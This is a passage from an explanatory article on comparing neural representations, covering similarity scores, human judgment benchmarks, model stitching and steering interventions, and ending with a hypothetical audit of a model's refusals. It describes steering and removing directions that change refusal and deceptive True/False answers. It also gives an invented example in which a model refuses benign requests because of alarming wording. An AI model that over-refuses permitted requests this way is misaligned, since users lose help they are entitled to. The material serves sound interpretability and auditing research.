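| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| VGG19 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| DINOv2 | 41.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| SimCLR | 38.8 | 51.0 | 56.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 |

The map brings the networks' scores closer together and changes their order. SimCLR, which learned from images without labels, rises from 17th of the 20 to fifth, while VGG19 falls from third to 11th. The middle column shows the results of only stretching or shrinking each coordinate, much as Nosofsky's weights do, but with one set of weights for all contexts. For CLIP, this simpler change produces about two thirds of the gain.

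A full map for a network with 1,024 coordinates has more than a million adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, the best-fitting network might not be the most human-like one.

### Can the test recover a known answer?

Avitan and Golan tested the comparison on simulated people. They fitted each of the 20 networks to the THINGS answers and adjusted its temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one of the fitted networks to generate answers to new questions in place of the human participants. Next, they went back to the original vectors of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, and fitted new maps to the simulated data. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict held-out answers best.

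They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network as the source 30 times. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The method succeeded in less than 20% of the simulations with a few thousand answers, less than 50% with 100,000 (a typical size for a small experiment), and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. When they added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off at about 70%.

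Identifying only the type of training was not much easier. Even with 4.2 million answers and only three broad types to choose from, the best-fitting network was of the right type about 73% of the time. If a study finds, for example, that networks trained with captions fit human judgments best, its explanation for that result could therefore easily be wrong.

The mistakes were systematic. CLIP ResNet-50 often predicted the answers best even when another network had produced them. For four of the 20 networks, more than one other network on average predicted the answers better than the network that produced them. Cutting every network to 500 dimensions, which made every map the same size, didn't help, so the number of adjustable weights wasn't the main problem.

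The method misidentifies networks partly because fitting pulls them all towards the same human-like arrangement. Before fitting, the distance tables of different networks typically had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5, and afterwards they were much more alike. A network that has to change a lot to fit human judgments is especially easy to misidentify. Its simulated answers reflect the new arrangement, but in the simulated contest it has to learn that change again from its original vectors, while a rival that was already close to the human arrangement has less to learn. CLIP ResNet-50 changed the least of all 20 networks, and Inception-ResNet-v2, which the method often failed to identify, changed the most.

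Networks were also harder to identify if their fitted vectors had a high effective dimension, probably because there was more to learn from the same number of answers. The effective dimension ranged from 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 to 218 for EfficientNet B7.

Restricting the map makes the right network easier to identify but lowers the accuracy of the predictions. Avitan and Golan found this trade-off from no map, through reweighted coordinates, to a full map. The exact success rates depend on which networks are compared. Comparisons with real human judgments are harder in one respect, because the human mind isn't one of the candidates.

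### The same question without noise

Human variability can't be the whole explanation, because a similar problem appears without it. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced brain recordings with the noise-free activity of a known artificial network and checked which of six designs matched it best. One candidate had the same design as the known network but, in all cases except one, came from a different training run.

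Linear regression, tested on held-out images, usually gave the right design the highest score but failed for several layers of three networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, it gave a higher score to CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who trusted that result would have inferred a feedback mechanism that didn't exist. Linear CKA, which doesn't fit a map between representations, gave the right design the highest score for every target tested, though some wrong designs scored almost as high.

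CKA had no such advantage when the exact design was missing from the candidates. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers with three targets to test whether the two families scored differently. The difference was not significant in 15 of the target layers with CKA and in 10 with regression. A raw comparison may therefore be better for recognising a close match, but neither method reliably shows which general kind of system produced the data.

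Natural photographs and realistic synthetic objects separated the designs better than pictures of texture and noise did. Avitan and Golan similarly recommend collecting human judgments on items where the candidate models disagree, because a set of three items can't distinguish between models that predict the same judgment for it.

Raw and fitted distances support different claims, so both are worth reporting, with reweighted coordinates as a middle case. Anyone who wants to name the most human-like model should first repeat the simulation with their own candidate models and number of answers.

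### Comparing two pairs at a time

The full order claim requires comparisons between pairs that have no item in common, which the odd-one-out task never makes. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, present a benchmark that makes these comparisons directly. Participants see two pairs of words or images and choose the more similar pair. So far, 115 people have given 25 answers each, or 2,875 answers on 872 different comparisons.

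Li and colleagues tested how often the raw cosines of 12 embedding models agreed with human judgments. Guessing would agree 50% of the time. Seven text models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the word comparisons, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. Five multimodal models averaged 52.2% to 56.5% over three kinds of comparison. They did best when both pairs were images (58.5% to 63.5%) and worst on words, where some scored below 50%.

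With only 100 word comparisons, a score of 0.65 has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so most of the text models' scores are too close together to rank.

More seriously, the participants barely agreed with each other. In the 161 comparisons that exactly two people judged, the two gave the same answer 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.056. For comparisons with three answers, a similar measure was 0.077. The design may explain this. The researchers formed the pairs by shuffling a list of words, so people often had to decide which of two pairs of unrelated words was less unrelated.

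The agreement rate limits any model's score. If a share $p$ of people prefer one answer, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Since two people agreed 52.8% of the time on average, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single person at most about 62% of the time. Nearly all of the 161 comparisons behind this agreement rate must have mixed images with words, since the other two kinds had about ten answers per comparison. The multimodal models scored 0.515 to 0.561 on the mixed comparisons, which is close to guessing, but the highest possible score there may not be much above 0.6. That limit is a rough estimate because it is based on so few comparisons.

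The benchmark's design is therefore sound for testing claims about order, but its first release provides little evidence about which model is best. A better version would use pairs that differ more clearly in similarity and collect many answers for each comparison.

### Training on human similarities

Human answers can reveal where a model's distances go wrong and also help correct them. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher model on THINGS. It reached 61.7% accuracy on test data, 85% of the way from guessing to their noise ceiling of 66.67%. They then used the teacher to generate similarity judgments for ImageNet photographs and trained other image models to match them. Each of these models' accuracy on THINGS tests rose by between 21% and 74% of its starting value.

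After such training, a high THINGS score shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the model's concepts are human-like. Holding out some of the answers, or even whole objects, isn't enough if the task and the kind of photograph stay the same, because a model can learn habits specific to that task. For example, people may rely on colour when choosing among three unrelated photographs but ignore it when sorting objects for a purpose. A fitted linear map raises the same concern to a lesser degree.

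The data that Born and colleagues used make a better test, because the answers came from a different task. Without any further fitting, the training raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.7% for DINOv2, from 47.1% to 57.1% for SigLIP and from 38.6% to 57.9% for ViT. So the benefit extends beyond THINGS, although the test isn't completely independent, because both the new task and the training used ImageNet photographs.

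Much of the benefit seems to come from reweighting information the models already had. When Born and colleagues fitted a linear map to the new data, the original DINOv2 reached 59.0% and the human-trained version 59.8%. The original SigLIP reached 58.2% and the human-trained version 59.5%. Only the human-trained ViT kept a large advantage, with 58.5% against 46.0% for the original.

Training on human similarities has also helped with ordinary tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues report significant improvements on standard machine-learning tests, and earlier work of this kind improved learning from a few examples and the detection of unusual images. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the models' concepts have become more human-like. To test that, researchers would need to use new objects and ask a different question. They could ask people to sort the objects for a purpose, such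 as deciding which would be dangerous to a child, and check whether the model's distances predict the groups better than they did before the training.

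## Test whether the model uses the distinctions the distances show

Distances can show how a model arranges its inputs, and even that people would arrange them the same way. But whether the model uses the distinctions in that arrangement depends on what its later layers do with it, which the distances don't measure.

### Swap safe and unsafe

Four kinds of request can be represented as the corners of a square. The first coordinate is 1 for safe requests and −1 for unsafe ones, and the second is 1 for polite requests and −1 for rude ones. Requests that differ in one respect are 2 apart, and requests that differ in both are about 2.83 apart.

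A second model puts the unsafe requests at 1 and the safe ones at −1. The distances between requests are the same as in the first model, so RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity all equal 1. But suppose that in both models the next layer triggers an answer whenever the first coordinate is positive. Then the first model answers the safe requests, and the second answers the unsafe ones.

Allowing rotations but not reflections in the comparison wouldn't expose the difference. If the vectors have a third coordinate that is always zero, a half turn around the second axis also swaps the two sides.

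Two models with identical vectors can behave differently if their next layers use different coordinates. One model might refuse unsafe requests because its next layer uses the first coordinate, while the other refuses rude requests because its next layer uses the second.

### Same vectors, different learning

Identical vectors don't guarantee that two models will learn in the same way either, as Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves for a model's final layer. Take two tasks with the same inputs and the same vectors. The answers to the first task are labels 1 and 2, and the answers to the second are labels 3 and 4. For each example, training changes the final layer's weights by an amount proportional to the product of the vector a and the error e, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The overlap between the updates for two examples is therefore

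$$(a^\top a')\,(e^\top e')$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 in each task, the errors are (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.3, 0.3). Their dot product is zero, so the two updates are at right angles, even though the RSA and CKA scores between the two sets of vectors are both 1. No score computed from the vectors alone can distinguish this pair of tasks from two copies of the same task.

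Sweeney also tested a case where the prompt stayed fixed and only the word counted as correct changed. The goal was to pick the training data that would help most with a new task. Choosing by scores based on the vectors alone was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while choosing by a score that included the errors was right 66.7% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains, scores based on vectors were competitive. The theorem shows what such scores can miss, but Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general.

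### Same rows, different columns

RSA and CKA compare two representations by their rows, each of which corresponds to an input. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compared the columns instead in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a critique aimed at both neuroscience and AI. They treated each neuron as a point and placed neurons with similar responses near each other. In the mouse retina, these points form separate clusters that match known cell types, but in the mouse's primary visual cortex they form a continuum.

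Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra loss that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate. The table compares each kind with ordinary networks, averaged over 20 training runs. The score in the last row measures whether two clouds of units have the same shape, and it doesn't require knowing which unit matches which.

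| Score | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Shape of the cloud of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

In the mouse recordings, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons scored near-perfectly when compared with the whole population. The correlation-based scores stayed high whether the chosen neurons were spread across the cloud or bunched in a few places. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more sensitive to their placement, and in one dataset of striped patterns its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons were bunched.

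RSA is designed to ignore which neuron does what, so the main result follows partly from that design. The difference in behaviour was also small. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%.

The organisation of the units matters more if some of them fail or are pruned. Suppose one model has a unit for safety and a unit for politeness, and another has the same square of four request types turned by 45 degrees. If the first model loses its politeness unit, it still separates safe from unsafe requests perfectly. If the second loses either unit, safe polite requests become identical to unsafe rude ones, or safe rude requests become identical to unsafe polite ones, depending on which unit it loses.

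### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one model's later layers can work with another model's vectors. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method for comparing networks:

1. Run an input through the early layers of model A, the sender.
2. Pass the resulting vector through a small map s, usually linear.
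3. Feed the output of s into the later layers of model B, the receiver.
4. Freeze both models, train only s on the task, and measure the error on new inputs.

The stitching penalty is the stitched model's error rate minus B's. If B is wrong 5% of the time and the stitched model 7%, the penalty is two percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random seeds could be stitched with a penalty of at most 3%. For networks trained with and without labels, the penalty was at most 5%, although their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The penalty was high when the sending network was untrained, especially at later layers, so the low penalties between trained networks weren't due to the map learning the task by itself.

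Stitching has some advantages over CKA. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can ignore them. The stitching penalty can also depend on the direction, since A's vectors may work in B when B's don't work in A. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues found in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that stitches with high accuracy could have quite different CKA scores.

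### When a stitch succeeds too easily

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. This shouldn't happen if stitching worked only when two layers represented the same things.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) then stitched together models that had almost nothing in common. One sender was trained to classify plain patches of colour, and the receiver was trained to classify grey handwritten digits. The stitched model classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits. They also joined the early layers of a photograph classifier to the last layer of a birdsong classifier, and the result sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong model's 78.0% on birdsong.

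One experiment replaced the sender with clusters of random numbers, one cluster per class, and stitched them into a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Stitching at the third block of layers or later gave at least 96.6% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the classifier on real photographs. Stitching at either of the first two blocks gave less than 5%.

A linear map can send K linearly independent cluster centres to any K targets, the same flexibility that gives CCA perfect scores for wide layers. A stitch can therefore succeed whenever the sender's clusters are tight and the receiver has a target for each class, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made the random clusters noisier.

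A trained map can also turn one class into another. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map so that the stitched model labeled each 0 as 1, each 1 as 2, and so on. This worked well in later layers. A map could likewise undo the swap of safe and unsafe, so a successful stitch wouldn't show that two models treat unsafe requests alike.

One remedy is to fit the map to the receiver's own vectors instead of the task. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) argues that training the map on the task can be very misleading. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) points out that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. The paper also reports that direct matching could still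 exploit shortcuts.

Athanasiadis and colleagues change the training inputs instead. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender gives it almost the same vector as the photograph. They then train the map so that the stitched model gives the same output on this altered image as the complete receiver does. If the receiver depends on features that the sender ignores, it will usually give different outputs for the altered image and the original, and the map will learn the wrong correspondence.

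In one test, the sender had learned to use a coloured pixel that revealed the class, and the receiver had learned from normal photographs. The two scored as very similar in deep layers under ordinary stitching, while the new method's score quickly fell to chance. The new method has so far been used only on image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of functional similarity to check it against.

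### Move a vector and measure the behaviour

An intervention changes the vector inside a single model and measures what happens to its output. If d is the supposed concept direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the vector at some layer, researchers usually make one of two changes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d$$

The first, called steering, moves the vector along d by a chosen amount α. The second removes the vector's component along d. If the model uses this direction, behaviour related to the concept should change as predicted, and other behaviour should stay much the same.

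In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the small language model Gemma 2-2B and found one direction that passed this test and several that failed. When they asked for JSON, a standard data format, the model always wrapped it in unnecessary formatting marks. Moving the vectors along the direction that passed removed the marks every time and left the answers correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length had this effect.

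They then asked the model questions it should decline to answer, about invented places such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear classifier perfectly separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones. But when they added the difference between the two groups' average vectors, the model declined less often and made up more answers. A second direction, built from the output weights for cautious opening words, reduced made-up answers only from about 70% to 40%.

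Researchers can therefore read a distinction perfectly from a model's vectors without being able to control the related behaviour along the same direction. Galeone and colleagues also tried to predict controllability from the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that produces it, but the angle was near its chance level for both controllable and uncontrollable behaviours.

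A change in behaviour also isn't enough to show that a model uses a distinction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a linear classifier that detected truth from a model's vectors when the model was told to answer True or False deceptively. They split the vectors into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's answer changed that answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the classifier changed 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

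In a test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 of the model's answers from True to False and four from False to True, without improving its accuracy. The features affected the model's answers, but removing them didn't make it more honest.

Intervening on one concept may also change others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts represented in only two dimensions. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, moving a vector by 1 along one of them moves it by −0.5 along each of the others.

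A failed intervention also needs follow-up, because the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or direction. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the objects' vectors clearly encoded the count in the last layer, but replacing them there did not change the answer. Replacing them in a middle layer did change it, although a classifier could recover little about the count there. The layer with the clearest distances may therefore be the wrong place to intervene.

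### How well do similarity scores track behaviour?

Some similarity scores do correlate with behaviour across many models. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. For each pair of models, it measured how similar their vectors were and how similar their classifications and errors were, then correlated the two. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for regression and 0.22 for CCA.

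These figures favour Procrustes and CKA for broad comparisons, but they probably overstate how much either measure shows about which distinctions a model uses. Bo and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each model's vectors to get its classifications, so the behaviour didn't come from the model's own later layers. They also included untrained networks, which differ from trained ones in both vectors and behaviour. Procrustes separated the two groups especially well, which may account for much of its advantage.

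*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested 276 pairs of language models by having them play games and write together. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better, but their writing was less novel, even after controls for model size and differences in performance. In a word-guessing game, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar.

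The link was strongest in the early layers, which suggests that it depends largely on how the models represent words. We may learn little from it about more abstract concepts such as harm. The pairs also included each model playing with itself.

Within a single model, similarity can be a poor predictor of behavior. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that two changes to a model's internal vectors produced similar levels of alignment but different effects on its vocabulary and on how strongly it expressed a persona.

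### Distances as a first screen

Distance tests are still a sensible place to start because they take little compute. Once the vectors are in memory, researchers can quickly test every layer for a concept, while an intervention requires running the model again for each layer, direction and strength. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) makes the same point about linear classifiers.

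The screen is also informative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 36 datasets, steering worked better when examples with and without a behaviour were well separated along the line between their averages. If the two groups overlap heavily, no single shift can move most of one group across to the other. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows theoretically that kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

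Human-like distances may also help a model learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn and Sucholutsky, 2023), AI agents chose among actions described in text and received rewards based on people's value judgments, such as how moral or fair an action was. Agents whose representations were more like people's generalised better and explored more safely. This may be because an agent that learns one action is bad also avoids actions it represents as similar. However, the choice task was simple, and the results concern how easily an agent learns a value. A trained model could still have human-like distances that don't affect its choices.

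### An audit of "harmful request"

In the earlier example, a company instructs its model to refuse requests that would harm animals. The auditor starts by writing a definition, such as "a request is harmful if a correct answer would make it easier to hurt an animal without a legitimate reason". The definition has to specify which reasons are legitimate, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the model is right to answer a question about killing a salmon quickly after catching it.

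Next, the auditor collects borderline cases, such as trapping rats, putting down a sick pet or boiling a lobster, and asks several people to apply the definition. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work. Cases that still divide people go into a separate set, because the model can't be clearly right or wrong about them.

For the distance test, the auditor writes 400 requests, 100 for each combination of intent and wording. The model would pass easily if, say, its distances had a correlation of 0.45 with the distances predicted from intent, the highest correlation in 200 shuffles was 0.02, and a linear classifier detected intent with 95% accuracy on requests it wasn't trained on.

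The auditor then uses half the requests to find the difference between the average harmful vector and the average benign one. On the other half, the intervention subtracts this difference from the harmful requests and adds it to the benign ones. A second intervention does the same for alarming and plain wording, and a third uses random directions of the same length. These are invented refusal rates, with 50 requests in each column:

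| Intervention | Harmful, alarming | Harmful, plain | Benign, alarming | Benign, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 14% | 88% | 6% |
| Swap intent | 90% | 14% | 90% | 8% |
| Swap wording | 16% | 86% | 12% | 84% |
| Random direction | 92% | 12% | 88% | 6% |

Swapping intent hardly changes the refusal rates. If the model used the intent direction, the swap would lower refusals in the first two columns and raise them in the last two. Swapping wording reverses the rates, which shows that the layer and the size of the shift were suitable for changing refusals. The model therefore refuses according to a request's wording, even though the vectors also contain its intent.

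An ordinary test could easily miss this. If 90% of harmful requests have alarming wording and 90% of benign ones have plain wording, this model refuses about 84% of harmful requests and 14% of benign ones.

Before concluding that the model never uses intent, the auditor should try other layers and remove several directions at once, since a model may store the same information in more than one place. Testing harm recognition and refusal separately also helps, because *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of the language models it studied. Real models may not fail the way the invented one does. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues in which the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts also controlled refusal.

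The last step is to test the model's behaviour on new requests by different writers, without changing the vectors. This test is necessary even when the intervention succeeds, because a direction that works on the auditor's examples may not work on other animals or other kinds of harm. Suppose the model refuses 9 of 60 plainly worded harmful requests about fish and 11 of 60 about dogs. The difference is well within chance, so it isn't evidence that the model treats fish as less of an animal than dogs. The model fails to refuse most of the requests about either animal.
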